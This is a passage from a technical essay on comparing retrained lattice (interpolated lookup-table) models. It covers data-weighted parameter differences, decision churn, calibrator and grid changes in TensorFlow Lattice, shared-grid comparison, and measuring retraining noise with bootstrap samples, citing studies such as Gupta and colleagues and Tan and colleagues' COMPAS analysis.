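The matrix in the middle has one row and one column per vertex. Each entry is the average product of two vertices' weights, so it is zero for vertices that never influence the same input. Computing the matrix requires a sample of inputs but no correct answers. We can then compare any number of later versions without going back to the sample, as long as the structure and the mix of inputs stay the same. A two-value grid with five inputs needs a 32 × 32 matrix. With sixteen inputs, the full matrix would have over four billion entries, so it is easier to run both models on the sample.

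In the listing example, suppose first that inputs are spread evenly over the square. The matrix entries are then 1/9 for a corner with itself, 1/18 for two neighbouring corners and 1/36 for two opposite ones. The mean squared change is

0.2² × 1/9 + 0.1² × 1/9 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 1/18 = 0.0033

Its square root, 0.058, is a typical size for the change. Now suppose that 95% of the pairs are different businesses on the same street, at (0.1, 0.9), and 5% are branches of a chain, at (0.9, 0.2). The scores of the first group fall by 0.007 and those of the second rise by 0.126. The typical change is now 0.029, half as large, although both tables have the same parameters as before. The mean change is about −0.0004, so someone who saw only the mean could conclude that nothing had happened.

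Function space distance is the average gap between two models' outputs. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, study how to estimate it for neural networks without storing the training data. Many existing methods use a formula much like the one above, with the parameter difference on both sides of a matrix. For a network, this formula is only an approximation around the old parameters, and Dhawan and colleagues show that it can perform poorly even when the matrix is exact, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. A table's output is linear in its parameters, so the formula is exact however much the parameters change. If a logistic function converts the output to a probability, the formula only approximates the change in that probability.

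Without this weighting, a comparison can mislead about the size of the difference. Guardiola, Pla and colleagues (2013), in *A learning algorithm concept for updating look-up tables for automotive applications*, measure how far a table is from a reference table by adding up the squared differences at all vertices. This suits their simulations, which scatter 1,000 inputs at random. They also fit tables with 170 values, covering engine speed and injected fuel, to a fast drive on a mountain road. Every value starts at zero, and the method corrects only the four around the engine's current state, so any value the drive never came near would still be zero at the end. An unweighted comparison with another engine's table would count the difference at that value in full, even though the value had no effect on the table's output during the drive.

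### Large differences that matter little

If only the parameter at one vertex changes, by Δθ, and a share s of the inputs falls in the cells around that vertex, the mean squared change in the model's output is at most s × Δθ². A large difference at a vertex that few inputs come near may therefore barely affect the model's average error.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) studies models that add up one learned curve per input, with each curve flat within each of a series of bins. One model, trained on the medical dataset MIMIC-II, had a sudden deep dip in one of its curves. The researchers drew 10,000 models from a set of models with similarly good performance. The curve jumped down at the same place in 7,012 of them, but it jumped up in some of the others. The bin held about 0.012% of the data. If the curve moves by 1 in that bin, the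 mean squared change in the model's output is 0.00012, the same as if every output had moved by 0.011. Two versions of the model could therefore differ greatly in this bin without either being noticeably more accurate.

A sensible display would therefore show the amount of data beside each difference. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool for editing additive models by hand that similarly shows a histogram of the training data for each input. The tool also updates the model's measured performance as the user changes a curve.

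A weakness of the weighting is that somebody has to choose the inputs to average over. In the video-ranking study by Gupta and colleagues, the training data came from clicks on videos that the existing system had already ranked highly. On held-out clicks, a model without monotonicity constraints was about 0.5% more accurate than one with them. In live use, where the system had to rank all videos, models with the constraints did better on measures of user engagement. According to the researchers, training had adjusted the unconstrained model's parameters in sparse regions to fit the dense ones slightly better, and live ranking depended on those sparse regions. Weighting by the click data would have made these parameters look unimportant. The inputs should come from the model's actual use wherever possible, but even then the average can be small while the few people whose inputs land on the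 changed vertex get the full difference.

### Small differences that flip decisions

A classifier makes a decision by comparing its output with a threshold, so a small change in the output can flip the decision if the old output was close to the threshold. Gupta and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 in their toy version of the listing problem. With the same threshold in the worked example, the pair at (0.9, 0.2) becomes a match because its output rises from 0.464 to 0.590.

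That flip is easy to anticipate, because the nearby corner (1, 0) also crosses the threshold. But a pair with the same street name and a title similarity of 0.35 stops being a match when its score falls from 0.510 to 0.475. Neither corner on that side of the square changes its decision, since one stays at 0.3 and the other goes from 0.9 to 0.8. Checking which parameters cross the threshold can therefore miss decisions that flip.

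Since no score rises by more than 0.2 or falls by more than 0.1, only pairs with old scores between 0.3 and 0.6 can flip. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, this rules out 43% of pairs without running the new model. Only a fifth of the remaining 57% flip, with about 10% of all pairs becoming matches and about 1% ceasing to be matches. The bounds don't show which pairs these are, so an exact count requires scoring a sample with both models.

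We also can't tell from Δθ whether the flips are improvements. In this example, about 11% of decisions change, and accuracy could go up, go down or stay the same depending on which answers are right. Changes that bring no gain in accuracy are called churn. To limit churn in their video ranking, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the training data so that the new model would stay closer to the existing one. Measuring churn requires the two tables and the correct answers for the inputs whose decisions changed.

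### Comparisons on real data

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) gives some idea of how informative such comparisons are for a related kind of model. It updates a linear model that predicts schools' average test scores. The old model used only the percentage of students who qualified for a reduced-price lunch, and its mean squared error was 0.122. The update has four steps: adding average income in the district, correcting the lunch coefficient to allow for this, adding the percentage of English learners, and adding spending per student. The error falls to 0.097, close to the best possible value of 0.095. The steps show clearly what changed, but the method deliberately looked for a new model that could be reached in a few steps, which ordinary retraining does not do.

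In the second step, the lunch coefficient had to change because income was added to the model, so its change can't be interpreted without the income coefficient. Tables avoid this difficulty because the difference at a vertex is the change in the output there, whatever happened to the other parameters.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) come closer to subtracting one table from another. They studied COMPAS, a commercial score that uses a secret method to rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They trained one additive model to imitate the scores and another to predict who actually reoffended. Both models used the same inputs and the same sample of people, so the researchers could subtract one model's curves from the other's. They chose additive models partly because they allow this subtraction, and they note that there is no obvious way to compare two decision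 trees or neural networks like this. Where necessary, they also put the two targets on a common scale so that the differences would not partly reflect the units.

The effects of prior offences, and of age between 20 and 70, were largely the same in both models. For defendants aged 18 and 19, the imitation of COMPAS assigned a low risk, while the model of actual outcomes put the risk highest for young people. The effects of race and gender also differed. To separate such differences from noise, Tan and colleagues retrained both models on many random splits of the data and put a 95% confidence interval around each difference. The interval accounts for the fact that two models trained on the same people tend to have correlated errors.

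This is good evidence that subtracting models can reveal specific differences that nobody had thought to look for. It is weaker evidence for the claim about retraining, because the two models had different targets. A retrained model usually has the same target and somewhat different data, so the differences may be much smaller and harder to tell from noise.

### Why the difference does not identify its cause

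COMPAS might rate 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk because it handles interactions between age and other inputs badly, because it uses information that Tan and colleagues did not have, or because such young people were rare in its training data. People aged 18 to 20 made up only about 3% of the researchers' own sample. The difference between the tables is consistent with all three explanations, and the researchers say that choosing between them would take further tests.

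The same is true of a retrained table, even a very simple one. Suppose that ten training examples sit exactly on the corner (1, 0), four of them are matches, and no other examples or penalties affect the parameter there. Least squares then stores their average label, 0.4. Adding five new matches raises it to 9/15 = 0.6, and so does correcting the labels of two old examples from non-match to match, which gives 6/10. Both changes give Δθ = 0.2, so we can't tell from the two tables which one happened.

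In realistic training, an example inside a cell affects the parameters at several of its corners, and a smoothness penalty spreads that effect to vertices further away. A parameter can therefore change even if nobody added, removed or relabelled an example in any of the cells around it.

Finding the training examples responsible for a difference is a separate problem, known as influence estimation, which involves estimating how a model would change if one training example were removed. Dhawan and colleagues use their distance between functions to help do this for neural networks, but they still have to specify which example to remove and what its loss was. For a table fitted by least squares with fixed quadratic penalties and no monotonicity constraints, the change can be computed exactly by deleting the example from the system of linear equations, solving it again, and comparing the two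 solutions. This requires the training set, which cannot be recovered from the tables.

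## When do two retrained tables have the same structure?

Parameter differences give the change in output only if each raw input gets the same interpolation weights in both models. Those weights depend on the grid, the interpolation rule and the calibrators, and retraining can alter the grid and the calibrators even if the code is unchanged. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to tables with "the same structure and the same features", but they don't specify what having the same structure requires.

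Two tables can have the same number of parameters but different structures. The paper's listing model has 1,728 parameters, with three grid values for each of three inputs and two for each of the other six. For those three inputs, the third value represents missing data. A model that instead used low, middle and high values for the same inputs would also have 1,728 parameters, but subtracting one table from the other would compare missing street names with perfect matches. Similarly, with two grid values per input, a model that uses title and street name has four parameters, as does one that uses title and phone number.

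To see what goes wrong in general, write c_old(x) and c_new(x) for the grid positions that the two models give to a raw input x. If both tables have the same grid, then

f_new(x) − f_old(x) = Δθ·φ(c_new(x)) + θ_old·[φ(c_new(x)) − φ(c_old(x))]

The first term is the output change due to the parameter differences. The second is the effect of reading the old table at a different position, and it is zero if the two mappings agree. If they differ, the second term can cancel the first, leaving the outputs unchanged despite the new parameters. It can also change the outputs when every parameter stays the same.

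### What retraining can move

The simplest structural change is a change in the range of an input. Suppose a model scores a pair of listings as 1 − distance/10, where distance is in kilometres. On a range of 0 to 10, a table with two vertices stores (1, 0). If the new training data include a pair 20 km apart, the range may become 0 to 20, and the table then represents the same line with the parameters (1, −1). The second parameter has fallen by 1, although no score within 10 km has changed. If the parameters had stayed at (1, 0) while the range doubled, Δθ would be zero, but the score at 10 km would have risen from 0 to 0.5.

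A single outlier can move the knots. TensorFlow Lattice places them with `compute_keypoints()`, which puts the first and last knots at the smallest and largest training values unless the user sets bounds. By default, it puts the inner knots at quantiles of the distinct values. For example, if the distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 km, five knots land at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 km. Adding distances of 30, 40, 50 and 60 km moves them to 1, 4, 7, 30 and 60 km. If the data have fewer distinct values than the requested number of knots, the function uses those values as the knots, so the number of knots can also change with the data.

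Moving an inner knot changes which shapes the calibrator can take, so it usually changes the grid position of most inputs. It doesn't by itself change any value stored in the table.

Category mappings can move further. Gupta and colleagues start training with the categories evenly spaced along the grid, in order of their average label. Two countries with similar averages may swap places in this order when new examples are added. Training the calibrators and the table together is a non-convex problem, so a different starting point can lead to a different solution. In the toy listing model, the parameters at grid value 1 apply to Germany, but after retraining they could apply to Canada.

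Cross-validation can change the grid. Gupta and colleagues start with two values per input and add one at a time as long as the accuracy improves. They also use cross-validation to choose the number of knots from 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and to decide whether missing data get their own vertices. Small differences in accuracy can therefore lead to a different structure when the procedure is repeated.

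After some of these changes, we can easily rewrite the tables so that they have the same structure. With multilinear interpolation, a two-vertex input with the values (0.2, 0.8) is the same as a three-vertex input with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), once we double its calibrator's outputs. If the new model has an extra input with two grid values, we can copy the old table into both slices, since the old model gives the same output whatever that input is. An old parameter of 0.4 might then correspond to new values of 0.3 and 0.6, which would show how the extra input splits those cases. If the new model replaces one input with another, we copy the old table along the new input and the new table along the old one, so that both tables include both inputs.

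### Trade-offs between calibrator and table

A harder problem arises when the structure looks identical but the calibrator and the table can share out the same function in different ways. Take one input with two categories, A and B, and a table with two vertices:

| | Position of A | Position of B | Parameters | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
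| Second model | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The parameters differ by −0.2 and +0.2, but the two models are the same function. Any first parameter up to 0.2 and any second parameter from 0.8 upwards can also give this function, if the two positions shift to compensate. In the second model, neither parameter is the output for any category.

With several inputs and multilinear interpolation, the same freedom remains, because the output is linear in each calibrated input within a cell. Simplex interpolation usually removes this freedom if the inputs interact, because the function has a crease along the cell's diagonal, and stretching one input would move the crease.

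Continuous inputs have a similar freedom once they have three or more vertices. Let x run from 0 to 1, and let the model compute f(x) = x. With the parameters (0, 0.5, 1), the calibrator is simply c(x) = 2x. With (0, 0.8, 1), the function is still x if the calibrator is

- c(x) = 1.25x for x up to 0.8
- c(x) = 5x − 3 for x from 0.8 to 1

For instance, this calibrator gives 0.5 at x = 0.4, so the table's output is 0.4, halfway between 0 and 0.8. The middle parameter rose by 0.3 because the middle vertex now corresponds to x = 0.8 instead of x = 0.5. Each parameter is a correct output of the model, but the two middle parameters are outputs for different inputs.

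Fixed knots narrow this choice but do not remove it. The table has a kink at its middle vertex unless the parameter there is 0.5, and the calibrator can cancel the kink only at one of its knots. So with knots at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle parameter can be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 without changing the function, and values close to these give nearly the same function. A Laplacian penalty on the table would favour 0.5, but only weakly, since the sum of squared differences is 0.5 there and 0.625 at the other two values.

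A continuous input with two vertices escapes the problem if the calibrator's endpoints are fixed, as they are in Gupta and colleagues' models. The two parameters must then equal the outputs at the lowest and highest raw values. Suppose every input is of this kind, and hold all but one of them at the ends of their ranges. The output is then

f(x) = θ_low + (θ_high − θ_low) × c(x)

Both parameters are outputs at known raw inputs, so the function determines them. It also determines the calibrator, as c(x) = (f(x) − θ_low)/(θ_high − θ_low), if the two parameters differ for at least one setting of the other inputs. If they never differ, neither the input nor its calibrator affects the output. So if two such models have the same ranges, any parameter difference is a change in the output at that corner.

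However, the largest change in score may not occur at a corner. For example, the earlier distance calibrator, with knots at 0, 100 and 1,000 metres and values 0, 0.6 and 1, could feed a table with parameters (1, 0). If retraining lowers the calibrator's middle value to 0.3 and leaves the table's parameters unchanged, the score at 100 metres rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A reader who looked only at Δθ would conclude that no score had changed, and the rule that no output can change by more than the largest parameter difference would fail.

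The main public library, TensorFlow Lattice, also doesn't fix the endpoints by default. Both options that pin them are off in *def __init__()*, the code that sets up a calibrator. A continuous input can then span only 0.2 to 0.8 of the grid and trade off against the table as the two categories did. According to TensorFlow's *tfl.layers.PWLCalibration*, these options, called clamps, ensure that a monotonic calibrator reaches its lowest and highest allowed outputs, but the page doesn't include that guarantee for other calibrators. It also describes a setting that lets training move the inner knots. All knots are fixed by default, and the first and last stay fixed even with that setting.

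For categories, TensorFlow's *tfl.layers.CategoricalCalibration* lists bounds on the learned numbers but no clamps. PyTorch Lattice's *feature config* also has no clamp option, and by default it sets two vertices and five fixed quantile knots for each continuous input. People who use these libraries' default settings therefore can't assume that their tables share the property of Gupta and colleagues' two-vertex tables.

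A calibrator can also follow the table. The ready-made models in TensorFlow's tutorial have an optional one that rescales the output. A table of (0, 1) followed by a calibrator that doubles its input gives the same outputs as a table of (0, 2) with nothing after it, so the output calibrators have to match too.

### Freezing the structure before retraining

The direct remedy is to reuse the old structure. TensorFlow's *tfl.configs.FeatureConfig* provides most of the necessary settings for each input:

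| What has to stay the same | How to keep it in TensorFlow Lattice |
|---|---|
| Range of a continuous input | Set the lower and upper clip bounds |
| Knots | Pass the old knots as an explicit list, with the type "fixed" |
| Ends of the calibrator | Require a monotonic calibrator and turn on both clamps |
| List of categories | Pass the same vocabulary in the same order |
| Number of grid values | Set the lattice size instead of searching for it again |
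| Learned calibrator values | Copy them from the old model and exclude them from training |

The last row is easy to forget but essential for comparing whole functions. The heart disease tutorial explicitly sets five knots for the cholesterol input, at 126, 210, 247, 286 and 564, and turns on both clamps. Rerunning it on new patients would keep those knots, but training would still choose new values at the three inner ones. The blood pressure input would get new knots as well as new values, because the tutorial computes its knots from the quantiles of the training data.

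Gupta and colleagues froze the calibrators when training on very large datasets. They split the examples into several sets, trained a table on each in parallel, and averaged the parameters, which makes no mathematical sense if the tables are calibrated differently. Subtracting one table's parameters from another's requires fixed calibrators for the same reason. Freezing the calibrators also simplifies retraining, because finding the best table is then a convex problem, provided the measure of error is convex.

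Reused calibrators may suit the new data badly. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much this lowers accuracy, but on the listing task, removing calibration from the continuous inputs altogether lowered it from 81.9% to 81.1%. Reusing the old calibrators would probably lower it by less, unless the inputs had shifted a lot. Freezing the input range is riskier because, according to TensorFlow's *tfl.layers.Lattice*, the table clips inputs that fall outside its grid. A model frozen at 0 to 10 km would therefore give a pair 15 km apart the same score as one 10 km apart. It is better to use knowledge of the input to choose a wide enough range at the start, as the heart disease tutorial does for age, with an upper bound of 100.

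People who work with related models have run into the same problem. Explainable boosting machines are additive models that store one value for each bin of an input, and the InterpretML library chooses the bins from the data. In *Question*, a GitHub thread started by the user mtl-tony (2023), one of the library's developers raised the idea of letting a new model reuse an old one's bins. The user welcomed the idea and added that it would help people compare versions of a model when they update it. The developer then outlined a method, mainly for models trained at separate locations, in which an empty "shell" model is created on representative data to define the bins and every model is then trained with those bins. The library can already merge models with different bins, but the merged model needs every cut from all of them, so the number of cuts grows with each merge.

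### Comparing on a shared grid in raw units

The same idea of keeping every cut works for interpolated tables that somebody has already retrained without freezing anything. Build a new grid in raw units, such as kilometres, that contains the knots of both models for every input. Run both models at each point of the grid and subtract. In the first example, where the old range was 0 to 10 km and the new one 0 to 20, the shared grid has three points:

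| Distance | Old output | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 km | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 km | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The old model clips distances above 10 km, so its output stays at 0 beyond that point. The spurious difference within 10 km is gone, and we can now see a real change that wasn't visible in the two original tables, which is that the new model penalises longer distances further. At 15 km the difference is −0.5, the same value that interpolating the last column gives.

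This exactness holds whenever both models use multilinear interpolation with two vertices per input. Neither model has a knot inside a box between neighbouring points of the shared grid, so each calibrated input is a straight-line function of the raw input there. Substituting straight-line functions for the inputs of a multilinear function keeps it multilinear, so both models and their difference are multilinear in the raw inputs within the box. A multilinear function on a box is determined by its corner values, so interpolating the stored differences gives the true difference everywhere in the box. All the results about parameter differences then apply, with the differences on the shared grid in place of Δθ.

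With three or more vertices per input, the shared grid must include the knots and every point where a calibrated input crosses an inner vertex, because the function can have a kink there even between knots. For example, if a calibrator rises linearly from 0.6 at 100 metres to 1.4 at 500 metres, the grid must include 300 metres, where the calibrator crosses the vertex at 1. If there is an output calibrator, the comparison is exact only for the values that enter it.

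The argument fails for simplex interpolation, because its creases run diagonally through the cells. Suppose a two-input table stores 1 at the top right corner and 0 at the other three. Under the simplex rule, its output is the smaller of x and y, so at (0.4, 0.5) it is 0.4. If we add a grid line at x = 0.5 and store the model's outputs on the finer grid, the output at the same point becomes 0.25, because the new cells have diagonals in different places. Differences on a shared grid are therefore still correct at the grid points but only approximate between them.

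The main drawback is the number of points in the combined grid. Two models with five knots per input and the same input ranges share the two end knots. If all the inner knots differ, the combined grid has eight values per input. With five inputs, as in Gupta and colleagues' advertisement model, the grid has 8^5 = 32,768 points, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. With twelve inputs, it has 8^12, or about 69 billion, and storing one four-byte number for each would take about 275 gigabytes. If the knots had stayed the same, the twelve-input grid would have 5^12 points, or about 244 million.

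There is a cheaper way to limit how far any output can have moved when both tables have the same grid and interpolation rule. For each input d, let s_d be the largest absolute difference between neighbouring old parameters along that input, and let m_d be the largest gap between the two calibrators. The output's slope in a calibrated input is never steeper than s_d, under either rule. The split of the change into two terms therefore gives

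|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ largest |Δθ| + s_1 m_1 + s_2 m_2 + … + s_D m_D

The gap between two calibrators is largest at one of their knots, so for twelve inputs with eight combined knots each, computing the bound takes only 96 comparisons of calibrator values and a pass through the two tables. In the example with the distance calibrator, Δθ is zero, s is 1 and m is 0.3, so the bound is 0.3, which equals the change at 100 metres. The bound can also be much larger than the true change. For the two identical models with categories A and B, it is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, although the true change is zero. So while a small bound shows that the model's output changed little, a large one may only mean that changes in the calibrator and the table offset each other.

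### Grids that adapt to the data

In some tables, training moves the grid lines. Lin, Lu and colleagues did this in *Nonuniform Lattice Regression for Modeling the Camera Imaging Pipeline*, which models how cameras turn raw sensor readings into finished colours. They fitted a table with evenly spaced grid lines and found where its errors were largest. Then they moved the lines for each colour channel towards those regions, while keeping some lines elsewhere, and fitted the table again.

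In one test with a Nikon camera, adapting the spacing of a 13 × 13 × 13 table cut its average error from 0.059 to 0.013. An evenly spaced 24 × 24 × 24 table, with over six times as many vertices, had an average error of 0.038. Adapting the spacing did not always reduce the largest error. In another Nikon test, the smaller table's maximum error rose from 0.225 to 0.264.

An adapted grid raises the same problem as the three-vertex example, on a larger scale. Moving the grid lines has the same effect as putting a calibrator in front of an evenly spaced grid. Since the errors depend on the training samples, retraining on new samples will generally move the lines, and the parameter with the same index will then be the output for a different colour. Colour tables have only three inputs, so a shared grid is practical. Two sets of 13 lines with the same first and last lines combine into at most 24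 lines per channel, or 13,824 points in total, and with multilinear interpolation the comparison on that grid is exact.

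## Which differences come from new data, and which from the fitting?

If two tables have the same structure, Δθ gives the exact change in every output. But the parameters can differ even when the population hasn't changed, because another sample or another random seed can produce a different table. To find out how the new examples changed the model, a reader has to know how large Δθ would have been from resampling or a new seed alone.

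This background noise can be large for predictions. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) drew ten bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the same training set) for each of nine chemistry datasets and trained a small neural network on each sample. Depending on the dataset, two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they classified 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules differently.

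### Vertices with little data

In the earlier example, the parameter on the corner (1, 0) is 0.4, the average of ten training examples, four of them matches. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/10) = 0.15, and two samples of ten from the same population would typically give parameters about 0.22 apart, so a difference of 0.2 is unremarkable. With 1,000 examples on the corner in each sample, the typical gap would be 0.022, and a difference of 0.2 would be strong evidence of a real change.

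Examples inside a cell contribute to several vertices. A simple measure of a vertex's support is its data weight, the sum of its interpolation weights over all training examples. The data weights of all the vertices add up to the number of examples. This measure is rough, because a hundred examples with a weight of 0.01 each give the same total as one example exactly on the vertex but constrain the parameter much less. Under least squares, a better guide is the sum of squared weights, which is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

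Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, show the effect of sparse data in additive models of car insurance claims. They trained one model on a random 70% of the training data and another on all of it. Because the split was random, both models describe the same population, so the differences between them are noise from sampling and fitting. In a model of claim frequency with one smooth curve per numerical input, the curve for vehicle age changed by far the most. The change was among old vehicles, where there were few examples, even though their measure of change gives less weight to parts of a curve with less data.

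### Two inputs that always agree

Plenty of data does not help if the inputs are too closely correlated. Suppose that the similarity of the titles, x, and the similarity of the street names, y, are equal in every training example, and call their common value t. Multilinear interpolation then gives

f(t, t) = (1 − t)² θ00 + t(1 − t)(θ10 + θ01) + t² θ11

The two off-diagonal parameters appear only as a sum, so the data cannot determine them separately. In the listing example, the old table had θ10 = 0.4 and θ01 = 0.3. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.1 would leave the output for every training example the same, but would raise the score for identical titles on completely different streets from 0.4 to 0.6. The interaction, θ11 − θ10 − θ01 + θ00, depends on the two parameters only through their sum, so the data still determine its value, 0.3.

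Simplex interpolation gives a weight of 1 − t to θ00 and t to θ11, and no weight to the other two corners. The data then fix neither of them, nor their sum. Something else has to settle their values. If the diagonal corners are 0.1 and 0.9 in both cases, and any penalty is weak, the possibilities are:

| What acts on the off-diagonal corners | Multilinear | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | sum of 0.7 | any values |
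| Data and monotonicity in both inputs | sum of 0.7, each from 0.1 to 0.6 | each from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Data and torsion penalty | sum of 0.7, any split | sum of 1, any split |
| Data and Laplacian penalty | 0.35 each | 0.5 each |

The torsion penalty depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so it does not determine how that sum is split between them. Gupta and colleagues note that all three penalties they discuss are convex but not strictly convex, so ties like this one can remain.

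With gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, the finished table then depends on the arbitrary starting values. Under the multilinear rule, the two off-diagonal corners always have equal weights, so each step changes both parameters by the same amount and their difference stays the same. Under the simplex rule without a penalty, neither parameter changes from its starting value.

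Real inputs are rarely identical, but nearly equal inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. The weights of the two corners differ by x(1 − y) − (1 − x)y = x − y, so the closer the inputs are, the harder it is to estimate the two parameters separately. If g is the typical gap between the inputs, σ the noise in the labels and n the number of examples, the standard error of half the difference between the two parameters is roughly σ/(g√n). With 1,000 examples and a noise of 0.4, this is 0.13 for a typical gap of 0.1, compared with 0.03 for inputs spread evenly over the square. Such an error raises one corner and lowers the other by the same amount, so when two inputs are closely correlated, large and opposite differences at these corners may be estimation error.

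### Penalties that spread a change

A penalty can spread a change to parts of the table with no new data, and the size of the effect depends on the penalty. In the earlier six-parameter table, the data fixed five values and left the top right corner undetermined. If new data raise the middle value in the top row from 8 to 8.5 and leave the other four fixed values unchanged, the corner rises by 0.25 under the Laplacian penalty, by 0.5 under the torsion penalty and by 1 under the Hessian penalty, which extends the top row's now steeper line. Under the Hessian penalty, the largest parameter difference is therefore at the corner, where there are no data.

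Choosing the penalty again can change the fitted values even more. Gupta and colleagues chose between the Laplacian and torsion penalties by cross-validation, but on the listing task the two gave test accuracies of 81.7% and 81.9%, not a significant difference. Because the accuracies are so close, a slightly different sample could reverse the choice and move the open corner from 9 to 7. Côté and Côté found that keeping the old settings usually made their boosted additive models more stable. Where this helped most, it cut the change in the curves by 41% and raised the prediction error by 1.1%.

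### Random training, with and without calibrators

If the calibrators are fixed, and the error measure and the penalties are convex, fitting the table is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. If no two tables tie for best, the best table does not depend on the starting values or the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with the same settings can then differ only because training stopped before reaching it. A simple check is to fit the table twice from different starting values. Any parameters that disagree either have not converged or are not determined by the data and penalties.

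Training the calibrators and the table together removes this guarantee, because the problem may not be convex in the calibrators even when the table is fixed. Gupta and colleagues used one set of starting values in all their experiments. Accuracy sometimes depended substantially on the initial step sizes, which they suspected was due to local optima. Their results don't show how far the parameters would have varied between runs.

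In a non-convex problem such as training a neural network, randomness in training can change the predictions even when the data stay the same. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained an image classifier on identical data. Two runs disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Fixing only the starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while fixing only the order of examples hardly helped. With both fixed, the disagreement fell to zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics processors, because that hardware does not always give exactly the same results.

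### The YouTube ranking study

The largest experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that sparse regions can distort a table even with hundreds of millions of examples. Their model has 3^12 = 531,441 parameters and ranks videos that a YouTube user might want to watch next, using inputs such as how often people watched the current video and the candidate in the same session. The researchers fixed the input preprocessing beforehand, so the problem was convex, and used simplex interpolation for speed.

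The researchers trained the model on pairs of candidate videos. In half of the pairs, a user had clicked a suggestion in second place or lower, and the model had to learn to score that video higher than the one directly above it, which the user had probably seen and passed over. The other half paired the clicked video with one that the existing system had ranked ten places lower, to keep the new ranking close to the old one. They used up to 400 million pairs for training and 25 million for testing.

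As described earlier, the model without monotonicity constraints did about 0.5% better on held-out clicks but worse in live use. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to unconstrained training distorting parameters in sparse regions for a little more accuracy in dense ones.

For example, suppose a distant vertex has a weight of 0.02 for the typical training example. Raising the outputs for such examples by 0.01 through this vertex alone would mean raising its parameter by 0.5. The benefit in the dense region is tiny, but there are almost no training examples near the distant vertex to counteract the distortion. A monotonicity constraint limits this distortion by keeping the parameter between its neighbours.

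The effect of sample size supports this account. Accuracy on click data was very good with 500,000 pairs, fewer than the number of parameters, and rose only slightly between 10 million and 400 million. A small fraction of the parameters controlled the function where the clicks were. If the examples had been spread evenly over the grid, each parameter would have contributed to the scores of nearly 20,000 videos in the full training set.

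However, Gupta and colleagues did not report how far the sparse parameters had moved. The constraints may also have helped for another reason. The researchers note that users may click on familiar videos even though they want fresh ones in the long run, and that a constraint on freshness can add this preference to the model when it is missing from the click data. The live result is therefore good evidence that the constraints helped, but only indirect evidence that the parameters had been distorted.

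The researchers could also have measured retraining noise with little extra work. In some runs, 100 computers each trained a table on a separate random part of the data, and the researchers averaged the tables. The standard deviation of a parameter across those tables, divided by √100 = 10, estimates the noise in its average, but they reported only accuracy. Without constraints, the averaged table was slightly more accurate than one trained on a single computer, possibly because some noise cancelled out, but with constraints it needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

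### Measuring the noise

A basic procedure for one retraining has four steps:

1. Freeze the grid, the calibrators, and the type and strength of every penalty.
2. Retrain on about 20 bootstrap samples of the old data, with a new random seed each time.
3. Record the standard deviation of each parameter across these runs (its spread), along with its data weight.
4. Report a difference only if it clearly exceeds the spread and the vertex has a reasonable data weight.

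The data weight is needed because a small spread does not always mean that the data support a parameter. The penalty may give a vertex with no data nearly the same value every time. Changing only the random seed is not enough either. Prastalo and Jablonka tested three methods that average over training randomness but keep the sample fixed, and none consistently reduced the disagreement between networks trained on different samples. As a precedent, they cite Riley and Collins, who retrained medical risk models on 1,000 bootstrap samples to see how much individual patients' estimates varied.

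The spread also needs adjusting for the overlap between the old and new data. If the new training set contains the n old examples and m more from the same population, a parameter that is a simple average would typically move by its spread times √(m/(n + m)). When 30% of the combined data are new, that movement is 0.55 times the spread. For two separate samples of equal size, the typical difference is 1.41 times the spread.

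Shuffling makes this formula unnecessary. The analyst pools the old and new examples, chooses at random which count as new, trains both tables, and records the differences. Repeating this shows how large the differences tend to be when there is no real change. Côté and Côté's random splits do the same for additive models.

For the listing example, the results might look like this, with invented figures for 1,000 examples:

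| Corner | Δθ | Typical difference after shuffling | Data weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 727 | No sign of a change |
| (1, 0) | +0.2 | 0.06 | 180 | Larger than the noise |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | Too little data to judge |
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.08 | 90 | Could easily be noise |

In a large table, some differences will exceed any fixed threshold by chance. A test with a 5% error rate would flag about 27,000 of the video model's 531,441 parameters even if nothing had changed. One remedy is to divide each difference by its typical size and keep only the largest ratio from each shuffle. By chance alone, the real update's largest ratio would exceed those from all of 19 shuffles about 1 time in 20.

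Measuring the noise in sums and contrasts of parameters is also useful. When two inputs are closely correlated, the off-diagonal corners may each be very uncertain while their sum is precise. A change in the interaction could then be well established even though neither corner passes the test alone.

### How far equally good models can differ

Retraining shows how far the parameters usually move, but they might be able to move much further without making the model noticeably worse. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* describes a way to approximate the set of additive models whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best, such as 1%. For a fixed set of bins, the approximation is an ellipsoid in parameter space. For a table with squared error, quadratic penalties and no other constraints, the set is exactly an ellipsoid.

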